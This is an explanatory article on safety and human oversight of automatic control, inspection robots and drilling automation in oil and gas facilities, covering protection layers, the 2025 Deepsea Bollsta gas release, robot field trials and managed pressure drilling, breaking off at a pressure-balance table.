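# Safety and oversight of autonomous robots and automated control in oil and gas facilities

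## How an oil and gas facility is kept safe

Oil and gas facilities are the wells, drilling rigs, platforms, processing plants, refineries and tank depots that extract hydrocarbons and turn them into fuels and raw materials. They hold large amounts of flammable fluid, often at high pressure, and companies have used automatic equipment to control it for decades. Computers adjust valves around the clock, drilling machines follow programmed sequences, and mobile robots now inspect places where a leak could hurt a person. Some newer software learns from data how to behave. Any of this equipment can fail or receive bad information, so safety depends partly on separate devices that limit the damage and partly on human oversight, meaning people's ability to understand what an automated system is doing and to correct or stop it in time.

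Most fires and explosions in the industry begin with a loss of containment, which means that fluid escapes from the pipe, tank or well that should hold it. The cause can be as ordinary as a burst hose. In 2026 a temporary hose burst on the Norwegian platform Heidrun A, in a section that exports gas at 136 bar. Production shut down automatically, as the engineering magazine Teknisk Ukeblad reported in *Gasslekkasje stengte Heidrun A* ("Gas leak shut Heidrun A").

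Escaped gas burns only if it mixes with air in the right proportion and meets a spark, a flame or a hot surface. Methane can burn at concentrations of about 4.4 to 17 percent by volume. Gas detectors report concentration as a percentage of the lower end of that range, the lower explosive limit (LEL), so at 100 percent LEL the air around the detector can burn. A fire or explosion may break neighbouring equipment, which releases more fuel. In 1988 a leak on the British platform Piper Alpha grew in this way into a fire that killed more than 160 people. *Principles for barrier management in the petroleum industry* (2017), from the Petroleum Safety Authority Norway (PSA, now Havtil), lists Piper Alpha among the accidents where protection failed, fell short or was missing.

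### The protection layers

Engineers use several separate safeguards, called protection layers, to keep a small upset from becoming an accident or to limit the harm if it does. Norwegian regulators call these "barriers" and include people's actions as well as hardware. Norway's Petroleum Safety Authority (PSA) sums up the planning task as "who does what with which equipment".

The first layer of protection in a processing plant is the control system, which in a large plant is usually a distributed control system (DCS). Its sensors, computers and valves keep pressure, temperature, level and flow near their targets during normal operation. If a value strays too far, an alarm sounds and an operator has to diagnose the problem and respond. Because this layer depends on one person's response, safety practitioners struggle to decide how much credit to give it, as *Using Alarms As An Independent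 Layer of Protection* describes.

The safety instrumented system comes next. It has its own sensors, logic and valves, and it automatically brings the process to a safe state when a limit is crossed. Mechanical protection stands behind it, although course slides from Purdue University describe the system as the last line of defence. A relief valve opens under pressure alone and sends fluid to a flare or vent. A wall around a storage tank contains spills. Emergency response comes last, when people muster, fight the fire and, if necessary, evacuate.

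Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) distinguishes between two kinds of automatic protection, trips and interlocks. A trip acts when a measurement passes a set point, and it should normally stay tripped until a person resets it. An interlock blocks an action that could create a hazard, such as opening a valve at the wrong moment, and releases automatically once the unsafe condition has cleared.

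The safe state is the condition equipment goes to when something fails. Shutting a valve or cutting power is enough for some processes, but others need an active measure, such as a flow of cooling water or an injection of a chemical that halts a reaction. HSE warns that this active protection depends heavily on electricity and other supplies, so a power cut can remove it when it is needed.

### The layer calculation

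A protection layer may sit idle for years, so engineers measure its reliability by its probability of failure on demand, the chance that it does not work when needed. They grade safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL), a scale from 1 to 4 defined in the international standard IEC 61508. For a function that rarely has to act, SIL 1 means a failure probability between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100, SIL 2 means between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, and each further level is ten times stricter.

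With invented numbers the basic sum runs as follows. Suppose that a dangerous upset, say a surge of pressure, occurs once in ten years. An operator who answers the alarm fails 1 time in 10. A safety instrumented system behind the operator fails 1 time in 100. An accident needs the upset and both failures:

0.1 per year × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 per year

That is one accident in 10,000 years. Without the safety instrumented system it would be one in 100 years.

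The invented figures are close to those in HSE's guidance. A company may not claim a failure rate lower than one in 100,000 hours for an ordinary control system, or about one failure in eleven years. For an operator, HSE takes 1 failure in 10 as typical and allows 1 in 100 only where the company has taken exceptional care with alarms, instructions and training. A company that claims better than 1 in 10 for an alarm has to treat the whole chain, including the operator, as a safety system with its own SIL.

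Multiplying the layers' failure probabilities is valid only if the layers are independent, meaning that the failure of one does not make the failure of the next more likely. The fuel depot at Buncefield, England, lost that independence in 2005, when a tank overflowed because its gauge had stuck and a switch did not work. According to HSE's *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill*, the investigators recommended, among other things, commonly agreed methods for working out the integrity level a site needs. The calculation also assumes that someone tests each layer, because hidden faults, like those in the emergency system of the rig Deepwater Horizon in 2010, show up only in a test or an emergency.

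Speed is a further condition, and one that a table of probabilities easily hides. A valve that closes perfectly but too late has failed.

### Deepsea Bollsta, 23 September 2025

The drilling rig Deepsea Bollsta was permanently plugging an old well on the Troll field, off western Norway, with 114 people on board. Equinor operates the field and Odfjell Drilling operates the rig. The job included cutting the casing, the steel pipe that lines the well, at a depth of 510 metres, about 160 metres below the seabed. Gas from the reservoir had risen behind the casing, probably soon after the well was drilled in 2007 and 2008. The cut released about 930 kilograms of it.

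A well has its own protection layers. The weight of the fluid inside it holds back pressure from below. If that fails, the crew closes the blowout preventer, a stack of valves and cutting rams on the wellhead. The one on the Deepsea Bollsta rig had two annular preventers, which squeeze a rubber ring around the drill pipe, three rams that seal around the pipe with steel blocks, and two cutting rams. A long pipe called the riser connects the blowout preventer to the rig. The diverter, at the top of the riser, cannot hold high pressure, but it can send gas in the riser overboard, away from people and sparks.

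That morning, neither of the well's own protection layers could work. The well held fresh water, and the mud behind the casing was thought to be about 30 percent denser, so fluid was bound to flow into the well after the cut. The blowout preventer was open, and the national regulator, the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority (Havtil), concluded that the distance was too short for anyone to have closed it before the flow passed. The crew's drawings nevertheless showed it as the well's second barrier. Its probability of failure on demand was acceptably low on paper, but close to 1 for this cut.

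The preventer was open because of a measurement made a day and a half before the cut, when technicians from the service company Baker Hughes lowered an acoustic tool into the well. The tool sends sound through the casing and calculates the acoustic impedance (density multiplied by the speed of sound) of the material behind it. Gas has a low impedance, liquid a higher one and cement usually a higher one still. The technicians first calibrated the tool at a depth of 500 to 600 metres, where everybody assumed there was liquid, but gas filled the space behind the casing from the wellhead down to about 648 metres.

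The calibration readings came out too low for liquid. Equinor's *Well Control Incident Troll Q-21* (2026) explains that in such cases the vendor's procedure told the technicians to switch off a correction constant. Switching it off raised the values by about 1.4 megarayls, on a scale where the expected value for liquid was 1.6, so gas now looked like liquid. The onshore specialists who interpreted the log did not know the constant could be switched off. Equinor's investigators write that the values then fell within the expected range, but Havtil found that they were still just outside the quality limits and that Equinor accepted them anyway.

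Equinor's internal rule required the preventer to be closed if hydrocarbons might be present and the closing time was too long. The planners read a clean log as proof that no hydrocarbons were present. They could have cut with the preventer closed by adding a swivel or a downhole motor to the drill string, but that takes extra parts and time, and Havtil thinks a push for efficiency may have weakened this older practice. After the accident, Equinor removed the hydrocarbon condition from the rule, so only the closing time counts now. This looks like the most useful change, because a badly calibrated log can no longer lead planners to leave the preventer open.

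After the casing parted, people and machines acted at almost the same time. The times below come from Havtil's reconstruction, and Havtil warns that some of the clocks were imprecise.

| Time | Step | Who or what started it |
|---|---|---|
| 03:58:17 | Diverter sequence begins | Crew, from the driller's cabin |
| 03:58:20 | First gas alarm, in an exhaust duct | Automatic |
| 03:58:22 | General alarm on the rig | Automatic |
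| 03:58:28 | Standby exhaust fan starts | Automatic |
| 03:58:30 | Non-critical equipment in open areas begins to lose power | Automatic |
| 03:58:33 | Annular preventer begins to close | Crew, from the driller's cabin |
| 03:58:59 | Annular preventer closed (estimate) | Follows the crew's command |

The crew took the first protective step, three seconds before any gas alarm. They had seen water rising through the drill floor but had to interpret it, because they expected some backflow from the heavier mud. Equinor's investigators rate that expectation as a weakness because it can slow the decision to close a well. Equinor (2026) gives 71 seconds for closing the preventer. Counting back from Havtil's estimate of when it closed puts the start at about 03:57:48, which fits Equinor's own time for the cut. That would mean some 45 seconds passed before the command and 26 while the rubber closed.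 Havtil's figures are not fully consistent, though. Elsewhere it gives 45 seconds as the normal closing time, and it puts six seconds between the two commands where its own log has sixteen.

An earlier release on the same field unfolded similarly. Gas drove seawater more than 30 metres up the derrick, and the annular preventer closed about a minute later, according to OE Digital's *Statoil Troll incident could have been fatal* (Statoil is Equinor's former name).

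The automatic steps followed fixed rules. On this rig, gas counts as confirmed when two detectors in the same area read 20 percent LEL, when one reads 40 percent, or when one reads 20 percent and nobody checks it within two minutes. Confirmed gas triggers a set list of actions that includes cutting power to non-critical equipment and starting an extra fan, so reaching a safe state involves more than stopping equipment. The shutdown also cut power to the unit that analyses the fluid and gas coming up from the well, and its live data did not return until 07:53. One design document classed that unit as essential and another classed it as non-essential.

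How close the rig came to an explosion is in dispute. Rune Nedregaard, a senior vice president at Equinor, said that all safety barriers had functioned as intended. That is fairly accurate for the barriers that responded after the cut, but not for those that should have prevented the release. Equinor's own investigators listed the calibration procedure as a broken barrier and six other barriers as weak. They judged ignition unlikely, with a modelled probability of about 1.3 percent in the shaker room, where vibrating screens clean the returning fluid, and 0.7 percent on the drill floor.

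Havtil holds that the release could have become a major accident. Its strongest evidence concerns a ventilation room two doors from the shaker room. Pressure readings indicate that air flowed from the shaker room into the ventilation room, which had no gas detector and held ordinary electrical equipment that the automatic shutdown does not switch off. Nobody knows what mixture formed there, so a low modelled probability for other rooms is only partly reassuring. If the cloud in the shaker room had ignited, Havtil thinks that room could have collapsed but the rig's main structure would have held.

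Havtil recorded 12 breaches of the regulations (non-conformities), six by Equinor and six by Odfjell Drilling. Equinor's breaches include the unchecked calibration, the use of a logging method it had never qualified for finding gas, and the cut without working well barriers. Several of Odfjell Drilling's directly concern human oversight. So many alarms sounded at once in the driller's cabin that the crew could hardly hear each other or the radio. Gauges showed suction in the shaker room of at least eight times the required level, which makes doors hard to open, but nobody had used the data. The one man in that room had to force a door to get out and suffered minor injuries. It took 21 minutes to account for everyone on board, against a requirement of 12. Havtil gave Equinor until 17 September 2026 to review how it manages risk in such operations and to plan improvements.

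### What automation changes

Technicians, onshore interpreters, planners and the rig's senior staff all had a chance to doubt the false reading on Deepsea Bollsta. When the staff reviewed the procedure, someone asked about cutting with the blowout preventer open, but they relied on the log to settle the question. Human review doesn't guarantee that an error will be caught, though it gave people more than a day to catch this one.

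Automatic control can turn a wrong reading into a wrong movement within seconds. If a pressure sensor on a vessel drifts and reads too low, the control system closes the outlet valve to raise the pressure. The true pressure climbs, but the valve keeps closing because the reading still looks low. Every part except the sensor is working as designed. A safety instrumented system with its own sensor, or a relief valve that needs no sensor, stops the sequence.

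Automation and autonomy pose this problem to different degrees. Automation, as used here, follows rules that an engineer has written down. The gas logic on Deepsea Bollsta always responds the same way to the same detector readings, and anyone with the chart can predict its response. An autonomous system chooses among actions. On the rig, it would have had to decide whether the water on the drill floor was harmless backflow or the start of a gas release, and then whether to use the diverter, the preventer or both, as the crew did that night. The boundary is not sharp, and a machine may be autonomous in one task and automatic in another.

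Autonomy makes errors harder to notice from outside. Markussen, van der Meulen and colleagues (2024), in their study for Havtil, *"State of the art" for responsible use of artificial intelligence in the petroleum sector*, point out that software may raise no alarm when it meets conditions it was not trained for. A protection layer can then act only if something separate from that software detects the danger. This is easy for a trip set to a single pressure limit, but harder as more functions move into software and no single measurement shows whether the whole operation is still safe. Human supervision is only a partial solution, since users understand a system less well as it grows more capable and complex, and small deviations are easy to miss. Markussen and colleagues therefore expect autonomous AI systems to be used first where a mistake can do little damage, in underwater vehicles and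 drones.

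## Robots that inspect hazardous areas and begin to turn valves

Markussen and colleagues forecast that autonomous systems will come first where a mistake does little damage. A robot that walks round a gas plant taking photographs fits that forecast, because if it photographs the wrong gauge, someone can send it back. Mistakes matter more when the robot has an arm and can turn a valve, or when it works on a platform where nobody lives and its camera may be the only quick way to check whether an alarm is real. Oil companies are working towards both uses.

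### The machines and a typical round

ANYmal X, from the Swiss company ANYbotics, walks on four legs. In narrow passages, where large robots can struggle, its legs let it step over pipes and move sideways, according to an article its maker wrote for the magazine Offshore. The Inspector, from the Austrian firm Taurob, and EX ROVR, from Mitsubishi Heavy Industries in Japan, drive on tracks and have "flippers", hinged extra tracks that lift them over steps. ExRobotics, in the Dutch city of Delft, sells a fourth robot, the ExR-2.5. These robots move among people and live equipment, unlike the pipe-handling machines on a drill floor. They carry ordinary and thermal cameras, microphones, gas sensors and usually a lidar, a scanner that measures distances with laser pulses.

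The most detailed public account of how an inspection round works comes from outside the oil and gas industry. *AutoInspect* (Staniaszek, Flatscher and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that Oxford University and the UK Atomic Energy Authority built for Spot, a four-legged robot from Boston Dynamics. The team has tried it at sites including a mock oil rig and a chemical plant.

A person drives the robot around the site by remote control while its lidar scans the surroundings. Software joins the scans into a three-dimensional map, then reduces the map to a graph of points joined by lines where the robot can travel. Operators correct the graph, mark the inspection points and the charging dock, and attach instructions to some lines, such as how to climb a staircase. A mission is a list of actions at marked points, which the software can reorder to shorten the robot's route.

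At the scheduled hour, the robot leaves its dock. Twice a second, the software compares the newest laser scan with the stored map to locate the robot. At each inspection point, the robot stops, aims its camera and takes the picture or reading. If something blocks the way, the software temporarily removes that line from the graph and calculates another route. After the last task, the robot returns to the dock to charge.

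*Utilization of Robots for Autonomous Inspection in Offshore Unmanned Facilities* (Hara, Sakurai and Tanigawa, 2025) describes software that reads a gauge from a photograph, using the positions of the needle and the ends of the scale. The readings are mostly useful for comparison with earlier ones. Magnus Rørvik Brandtzæg, a technology manager at Equinor, told Offshore Technology that a robot can report a rise of one degree over a week, which a person with a clipboard would hardly notice. Equinor also has software that estimates from video how much oil remains in the sight glass of a pump with no instruments. The Oxford system compares laser scans from different rounds and marks objects that have appeared or moved. The findings go to a maintenance system or a control room, where people decide what to do.

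These robots have very little autonomy in choosing their actions. Their software decides little more than how to get around an obstacle. The Net Zero Technology Centre's *Autonomous robots for offshore inspection* describes Taurob's early robots as running pre-planned missions under human supervision, and most robots on sites today work the same way.

### Keeping the robot from igniting gas

Plant engineers divide hazardous areas into zones by how often flammable gas is in the air. In Zone 0, gas is present continuously or for long periods, as in the vapour space of a fuel tank. In Zone 1, gas is likely to be present occasionally in normal operation, for instance near a vent. In Zone 2, gas is unlikely to be present in normal operation and would not last long.

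A robot's motors, electronics and large battery could each ignite gas in these areas through a spark or a hot surface. ANYbotics' *ANYmal X Technical Specifications* describes a main body filled with pressurised nitrogen, which keeps flammable gas out as long as the pressure inside is higher than outside. Other parts rely on housings strong enough to contain a small internal explosion, or on circuits with too little energy to make a dangerous spark. Laser light must also stay weak, which is one reason Hara and colleagues report a limited choice of sensors for certified robots.

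The code on a robot's certificate shows which gases it may work around and how hot its surfaces may get. ANYmal X is certified IIB T4. IIB covers gases such as ethylene but not hydrogen, which ignites more easily, and T4 means that no exposed surface gets hotter than 135°C. EX ROVR is certified IIB+H2 T3, so it may work around hydrogen, but its surfaces may reach 200°C. Natural gas ignites at a much higher temperature, though some heavier vapours, such as heptane, ignite only a little above 200°C.

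Certification schemes differ by region, and certification can be less complete than brochures suggest. ANYbotics' *Autonomous inspection for oil & gas* lists a certificate under ATEX, the European Union's rules for explosive atmospheres, covering Zones 1 and 2. Approval under the international scheme, IECEx, is due "with first production", although the older data sheet presented the robot as certified under both. In the United States, UL Solutions tested the ExR-2.5 under its robot standard, UL 6260, in normal and fault conditions, according to The Robot Report's *ExRobotics launches UL-certified inspection robot for hazardous environments* (2026). Fault tests matter because a robot that is safe when working properly may be unsafe after a short circuit.

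Temperature is another limit. Hara and colleagues list −25 to 50°C as the range a robot may face offshore, but the EX ROVR they tested is rated for 0 to 40°C and up to 80 percent humidity. The ANYmal X data sheet gives the same 0 to 40°C range. Temperatures during a winter inspection round in the North Sea could easily fall outside it.

An explosion certificate covers only the risk of ignition, not whether the robot will stay on its feet or read a gauge correctly. ANYbotics tells customers that their permit procedures still apply and that the robot's gas sensors do not replace fixed detectors or safety-rated alarms. A company should therefore not count this kind of inspection robot as a protection layer in its layer calculation.

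### What the robot does when something fails

Some problems have simple solutions. A robot can stop for an obstacle or go around it. When the battery runs low, the Oxford software blocks new missions, including any that a person requests, and sends the robot to the nearest dock. An emergency stop cuts the drive regardless of what the navigation software is doing. This works well for a tracked robot, but a legged robot needs its motors to stay upright, so an emergency stop on a staircase could make it fall. ANYbotics requires guardrails on stairs that ANYmal X uses.

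Loss of communication is harder to handle. ANYmal X continues its stored mission when it loses its connection and sends its data when the connection returns, according to ANYbotics' *ANYmal X*. The Oxford robot also needs a network only to receive commands. This is probably right for inspection, since a robot that stopped whenever a steel vessel blocked the signal would often be stranded. But nobody in the control room can stop or redirect a robot while it is disconnected.

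The Oxford software needs a good initial estimate of the robot's position to match a scan to the map. If that estimate drifts too far, the software can't match the scan or calculate a route to the dock, so the robot can do little except stand still until a person resets its position.

In some places, though, standing still is a poor safe state because the robot could block an escape route. The arm-equipped model that Taurob is developing weighs 145 kilograms, and one person could not push it aside on a smoke-filled staircase. The muster on Deepsea Bollsta was slow even without a robot in the way.

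An automatic power cut like the one on that rig does not shut down a robot in a gas leak, because the robot runs on its own battery. A robot without explosion protection has to leave early or switch itself off at a low gas reading, and if it switches off, its warm motors and charged battery remain in the cloud. A robot certified as explosion-protected can stay with little risk of ignition and may be useful because it can look for the source. But if it freezes in the cloud, it cannot search, and someone eventually has to fetch it.

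The right safe state therefore depends on where the robot is and what the plant is doing. Operators could record this in the graph that guides the Oxford robot, since they can attach information to each point and line. They could mark escape routes as places where the robot must never wait, and mark other spots where it may. A signal from the plant's fixed gas detectors could then send the robot to one of those spots, provided it has enough battery and its position is known.

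Six British regulatory and assurance bodies, including HSE, met in Manchester in 2024 to discuss autonomous inspection robots. Abeywickrama, Wheeler and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics and Autonomous Systems*, report that the evidence for a robot's safety should cover its fallback modes as well as normal operation. It should also show that operators can step in, that the robot can recover from a malfunction, and that its safety system is independent of its AI.

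### Field trials and reported failures

Most published results come from companies that sell the robots. In 2023 Equinor tested ANYmal X for five weeks at K-Lab, a full-scale test facility inside the gas processing plant at Kårstø in western Norway. ANYbotics' *ANYmal X complete Five-Week Test Program at Equinor Lab* reports more than 30 inspection missions on several levels, most of them autonomous, in heavy rain, at 0°C and in winds of 20 metres per second. That is about one mission a day. ANYbotics says a detailed test report also identifies improvements to make, but does not list them.

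Later in 2023 Aker BP, a Norwegian oil company, tested the robot at its Valhall field in the North Sea. ANYbotics' *ANYmal Closes the Remote Inspection Loop with Aker BP and Cognite* (2023) describes the trial, which covered two decks and 70 inspection points. Staff practised interrupting a mission, taking over from shore, investigating and then letting the robot resume. They also tried using the robot as a first response to false alarms. These are the right things to test for human oversight, but the announcement gives no success rates. An Aker BP engineer says only that it was a good test and that the team learned a lot.

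The deployment at Northern Lights, a carbon dioxide storage terminal that Equinor operates near Bergen, has lasted longer. Since November 2024 an ANYmal D, the version without explosion protection, has inspected the site, measured carbon dioxide in the air and checked the perimeter. The terminal normally has no staff, and the control room is half an hour away. ANYbotics' *ANYmal deployed at Northern Lights CCS Facility* says that within two weeks the robot ran a mission through Equinor's software with nobody supervising on site. Brandtzæg confirmed the quick start and said operators now create missions themselves, which is better evidence of usefulness than a demonstration.

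Brandtzæg also told Offshore Technology that the robot once tripped and fell into a ditch that staff had cordoned off but had not yet added to its mission. The cordon did not stop the robot, which was following its stored route. Process plants change every day as workers put up scaffolding and remove floor gratings for maintenance. Whoever issues the permit for such work would also have to update the robot's map, or the robot may walk into a hole.

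Hara and colleagues, who work for the control-system supplier Yokogawa, tested EX ROVR at a company factory in Komagane, Japan. Outdoor stairs and a rooftop with gauges, valves and rotating machines stood in for a platform. The robot used a closed private mobile network because many platforms allow no outside connection. It met the pass criterion by collecting the specified data at every inspection point. The software read gauges correctly in shade, at night, through dirt and from angles of up to 30 degrees, but backlight and rain spoiled some pictures. An obstacle on a landing and a narrow passage would have stopped the robot, so staff built a wooden base for it to drive over. The trial shows that a robot can complete a route people have adapted to it, but it is weaker evidence of how the robot would perform on an old platform. Yokogawa, which sells the management software, does not state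 how many rounds the robot made.

The oil company TotalEnergies has more operating experience and has been fairly open about failures. Its robotics head, Eric Bartoli, told Maslin (2021, *Meet Your New Offshore Robotic Co-workers; Charles, Eddie, ANYmal & Spot*) that the robot's tracks were destroyed within three weeks in its first trials on grated floors. On a Dutch platform, the team found that the robot would have to open doors because the platform had wind shields. After a year at a gas plant in Shetland, TotalEnergies put the robots' reliability at 97 percent, without saying what the figure counts. In 2023 the company sent two robots to Pazflor, a production vessel off Angola, to inspect some 1,700 points. *TotalEnergies' Most Complex Robot Pilot Underway Offshore Angola*, in the Journal of Petroleum Technology, reported that at the start of the pilot the company expected them to manage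 96 percent of the inspection tasks that people usually do twice a year.

The best failure data come from Staniaszek and colleagues, who logged every time a person had to step in during two long runs near Oxford, one in a robotics test hall and the other beside the JET fusion reactor. Both sites are indoors and easier for a robot than an oil platform.

| | Test hall, 2023 | JET reactor, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
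| Length of run | 49 days | 35 days |
| Missions | 84 | 81 |
| Time spent on missions | 13 hours | 19.5 hours |
| Minor interventions | 12 | 10 |
| Repairs to part of the system | 9 | 1 |
| Full restarts | 4 | 5 |
| Longest run without a repair or restart | 14 days | 15 days |

In the test hall, the robot completed 673 of 730 inspection actions, about 92 percent. People repaired or restarted it 13 times, or roughly once every 90 hours (the paper gives 78, which does not match its own counts). The robot spent only 13 hours on missions, so this was one repair or restart per working hour. At JET, the rate was one per a little over three working hours. These robots spend most of their time on the dock, so figures in days make them look more reliable than they are during missions.

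In the test hall, heat slowed the processor over time and disrupted the software that tracks position, a fault that a short demonstration would probably have missed. The full restarts at JET were caused by a program that occasionally shut down all of the robot's software when an operator reconnected to supervise it.

ExRobotics' commercial director told Laursen, in *Patrolling Robots Take Their Next Steps Offshore*, that a robot had worked for six months on an unmanned platform in South East Asia without human intervention, after staff programmed it from an office 1,000 kilometres away. If "intervention" means a visit to the platform, staff could still have restarted the robot remotely any number of times.

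### From looking to turning valves

Pilots on ships already turn valves on the seabed with remotely operated vehicles, and Equinor wants underwater drones to take over some of that work. The main attempt above water is ARGOS (Autonomous Robots for Gas and Oil Sites), which began as a competition that TotalEnergies launched in 2014 and Taurob won. The present project, which also includes Equinor, Petrobras and the Abu Dhabi company ADNOC, is developing the 145-kilogram "operator" robot. Taurob says the robot's arm can lift up to 75 kilograms close to the body and apply about 150 newton metres of torque, enough for many hand-operated valves.

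The schedule has slipped repeatedly. The partners once aimed to introduce such robots by 2024, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Ground robots head offshore*. TotalEnergies first gave early 2024 as the date it received the operator robot for testing, then gave the end of that year in *Autonomous robots on oil & gas sites*. In May 2026 ADNOC (2026) announced that Taurob's inspection robot was at work in its Taweelah gas compression plant and that the operator robot would be operational by the end of 2026. Taurob's website still labelled the operator robot a prototype in August, and there seems to have been no announcement by early December that it had entered service.

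Marc Dassler, who runs the software company Energy Robotics, told Laursen that robots could already press buttons and move levers, and that people first need to build trust in them. Trust is a poor guide, because hundreds of flawless inspection rounds show little about what happens when a robot turns the wrong valve. On an inspection round, going to the wrong valve only results in a photograph of the wrong one.

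Suppose a maintenance crew has isolated and emptied one of two identical filters, and the robot's task is to open its drain. If the robot opens the drain on the neighbouring filter, which is in service, flammable fluid escapes under pressure, and gas detectors and the automatic shutdown have to limit the leak. Opening a valve between high-pressure and low-pressure sections can burst the weaker pipework unless a downstream relief valve can carry the flow. If the robot closes the isolation valve beneath a relief valve, the plant keeps running normally without that protection, and the fault stays hidden until the pressure next rises.

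Before the robot turns a valve, a person should confirm that it is the right one by checking both the robot's position on the map and the valve tag read by its camera against the work permit. The position alone is not enough. The Oxford robot, for example, lost its position three times in 49 days. An interlock outside the robot's software could use fixed pressure sensors to keep the arm unpowered unless the pipe is at the expected pressure. People can put mechanical locks on valves that the robot must never touch, such as those beneath relief valves or on the firewater supply. A torque limit keeps the arm from snapping a stuck valve stem.

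To use invented numbers, a robot that turns 20 valves a day and goes to the wrong one once in 10,000 times would turn 0.73 wrong valves a year. If the pressure interlock fails to stop 1 in 100 of these, a wrong movement gets through about once in 137 years. Having a person approve each movement adds very little protection, rather than another factor of ten, if that person sees only the robot's own photograph and the robot is standing at the wrong filter with a tag too dirty to read.

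The same weakness affects the check afterwards if it relies on the robot's camera, as it may when a hand-operated valve has no position sensor. Many do not. A robot at the wrong valve will return a clear picture of that valve in the expected position. A change in flow or pressure on a fixed instrument is better evidence because it does not depend on the robot's estimate of its own location.

An inspection robot that loses communication can carry on, but the right response for a robot halfway through turning a valve depends on what the valve does. It should probably close a drain valve again, but finish opening a cooling-water supply valve. Engineers would have to define the safe state for each task before the robot sets out. Taurob lists an onboard safety controller rated SIL 2, which is suited to limiting the robot's own movements but has no information about whether a given valve should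 be open.

### Platforms without a permanent crew

In 2023 Aker BP was aiming to run selected platforms without a permanent crew by 2027 to 2029, and TotalEnergies wants facilities that people can leave unattended for a year at a time. The safety argument for this is strong because people who stay ashore aren't exposed to platform fires or helicopter accidents on the way there.

The Journal of Petroleum Technology describes two ways TotalEnergies considered running platforms with no people on board. The first was to automate almost everything, which meant buying and maintaining more instruments and motorised valves. The company chose the second, which keeps automation for safety and process control and leaves the remaining work to robots. This is cheaper and easier to fit to old platforms, and it keeps the automatic shutdown independent of the robot. But many valves will still have no position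 sensor, so when no one is on board, only the robot can see or move them.

When a gas detector trips, the platform shuts down by itself, and operators on shore want to know whether the gas is real. The shutdown may have cut power to the robot's dock, leaving it only its battery, which lasts about three hours on ANYmal X. The wireless network may be down too. If the robot has to leave its programmed route, someone has to drive it by camera, which Hara and colleagues call extremely difficult, particularly for less experienced operators. They built a three-dimensional map display to make it easier. The robot matters most when bad weather keeps helicopters from flying, but the strongest wind ANYbotics reports from Kårstø is a gale, and the North Sea has stronger winds every winter.

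Based on the Oxford figures, a robot would fail to complete about 8 in 100 checks, close to the 1 in 10 failure rate that HSE takes as typical for an operator responding to an alarm. A missed check does little harm if the platform stays shut down until people arrive. A false all-clear is worse, because someone on shore may restart production while there is still a leak. The control room therefore needs a firm rule to treat an alarm as real if the robot doesn't report back, and not to let a clear image of one spot override a reading from a fixed detector. The platform will lose production every time the robot gets stuck, which will put pressure on the people who have to apply the rule.

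A second robot, as at Pazflor, helps if one falls over or runs out of charge. It helps much less against a software fault, which both robots would share if they were the same model. A program shut down the Oxford robot when an operator reconnected. On an unstaffed platform, the same fault would shut the robot down when the control room logged in to look at an alarm.

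## Automated drilling and the Mærsk Gallant pressure loss

A plant usually keeps running when an inspection robot breaks down. Failures in drilling rig software can be more serious because the software can lift and turn the pipe, run the pumps and, in one drilling method, adjust a valve that keeps oil and gas from flowing into the well. On Mærsk Gallant, a rig that has drilled very high-pressure wells off Norway, a sensor failed and the software opened that valve too far.

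### How an automated rig drills

A rig drills with a bit at the bottom of a string of steel pipes screwed end to end. A winch called the drawworks raises and lowers the string, and a motor called the top drive, which hangs in the derrick, turns it. Pumps push drilling mud, a dense fluid, down the inside of the pipe. The mud flows out through the bit and returns up the annulus, the ring-shaped gap around the pipe, carrying broken rock with it.

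On an automated rig, software does part of the driller's work by repeatedly comparing a measurement with a target and adjusting a machine to close the gap. Ottermo, Wille and colleagues describe two difficulties with this in *Reporting of incidents in automated systems during drilling operations* (2023), a study by the research institute SINTEF for the Norwegian regulator. The winch line and the drill string both stretch under load, so the software must correct for the stretch to work out the bit's position from the angle of the drum. The string also twists like a spring. The bit can repeatedly stick while the top drive keeps turning, then break loose and spin too fast, which wears out the equipment near it. Software can damp this cycle by adjusting the top drive or easing the weight on the bit.

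The drill string needs more pipe about every 30 metres. The software stops the rotation and slows the pumps to a stop, and wedges in the drill floor take the weight of the string. The top drive disconnects, a pipe racker fetches a stand (two or three pipes already screwed together) from storage, and a machine called an iron roughneck screws it on. Then the pumps start again. The control software needs the position and speed of every machine, because a wrong value can cause a collision. When a position sensor fails, crews sometimes override the anti-collision system to keep working.

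To change a worn bit, the crew has to pull the whole drill string out of the well, an operation called tripping. The string acts like a loose piston, so pulling it up too fast lowers the pressure beneath it and running it in too fast raises the pressure. The software therefore caps the hoisting speed. Drillers can feel the cap as jerks in the string, and some would rather have full control.

Sensors near the bit send data up as signals through the mud or the well. Pipe with a built-in cable carries data far faster but costs far more. Some automated systems act directly on this data, while others only advise the driller.

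### Holding back a reservoir with a valve

Rock deep underground contains fluid under pressure. If the pressure in the well falls below the fluid's pressure, the fluid flows into the well. Drillers call this an influx or a kick, and it can become a blowout if it isn't stopped. If the pressure in the well is too high, the rock cracks and drilling mud drains into it.

In conventional drilling, the density of the mud does most of the work of staying between these two limits. Changing the density is slow, because the crew has to mix new mud and pump it round the well. Managed pressure drilling (MPD) adds a quicker adjustment. A rotating seal closes the top of the annulus, so the returning mud has to leave through an adjustable valve, the choke. Partly closing the choke raises the pressure all the way down the well. The balance at the bottom is

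bottom pressure = mud density × g × depth + friction + valve pressure

where g is the acceleration due to gravity, the depth is vertical, and the friction is the extra pressure it takes to push mud up the annulus.

Take an invented well 3,000 metres deep, filled with mud of 1,500 kilograms per cubic metre. The mud column alone gives 1,500 × 9.81 × 3,000, or about 441 bar. With 15 bar of friction and 20 bar from the valve, the sum is

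441 + 15 + 20 = 476 bar

If the fluid in the rock is at 460 bar, the well has 16 bar to spare. If the valve opens fully, 456 bar remain and fluid enters the well. The friction exists only while the mud is moving, which gives four cases:

| Situation | Mud column | Friction | Valve | Bottom pressure | Margin over 460 bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drilling | 441 | 15 | 20 | 476 | +16 |
| Pumps stopped, valve compensates | 441 | 0 | 35 | 476 | +16 |
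| Drilling, valve fully open | 441 | 15 | 0 | 456 | −4 |
| Pumps stopped, valve fully open | 441 | 0 | 0 | 441 | −19 |

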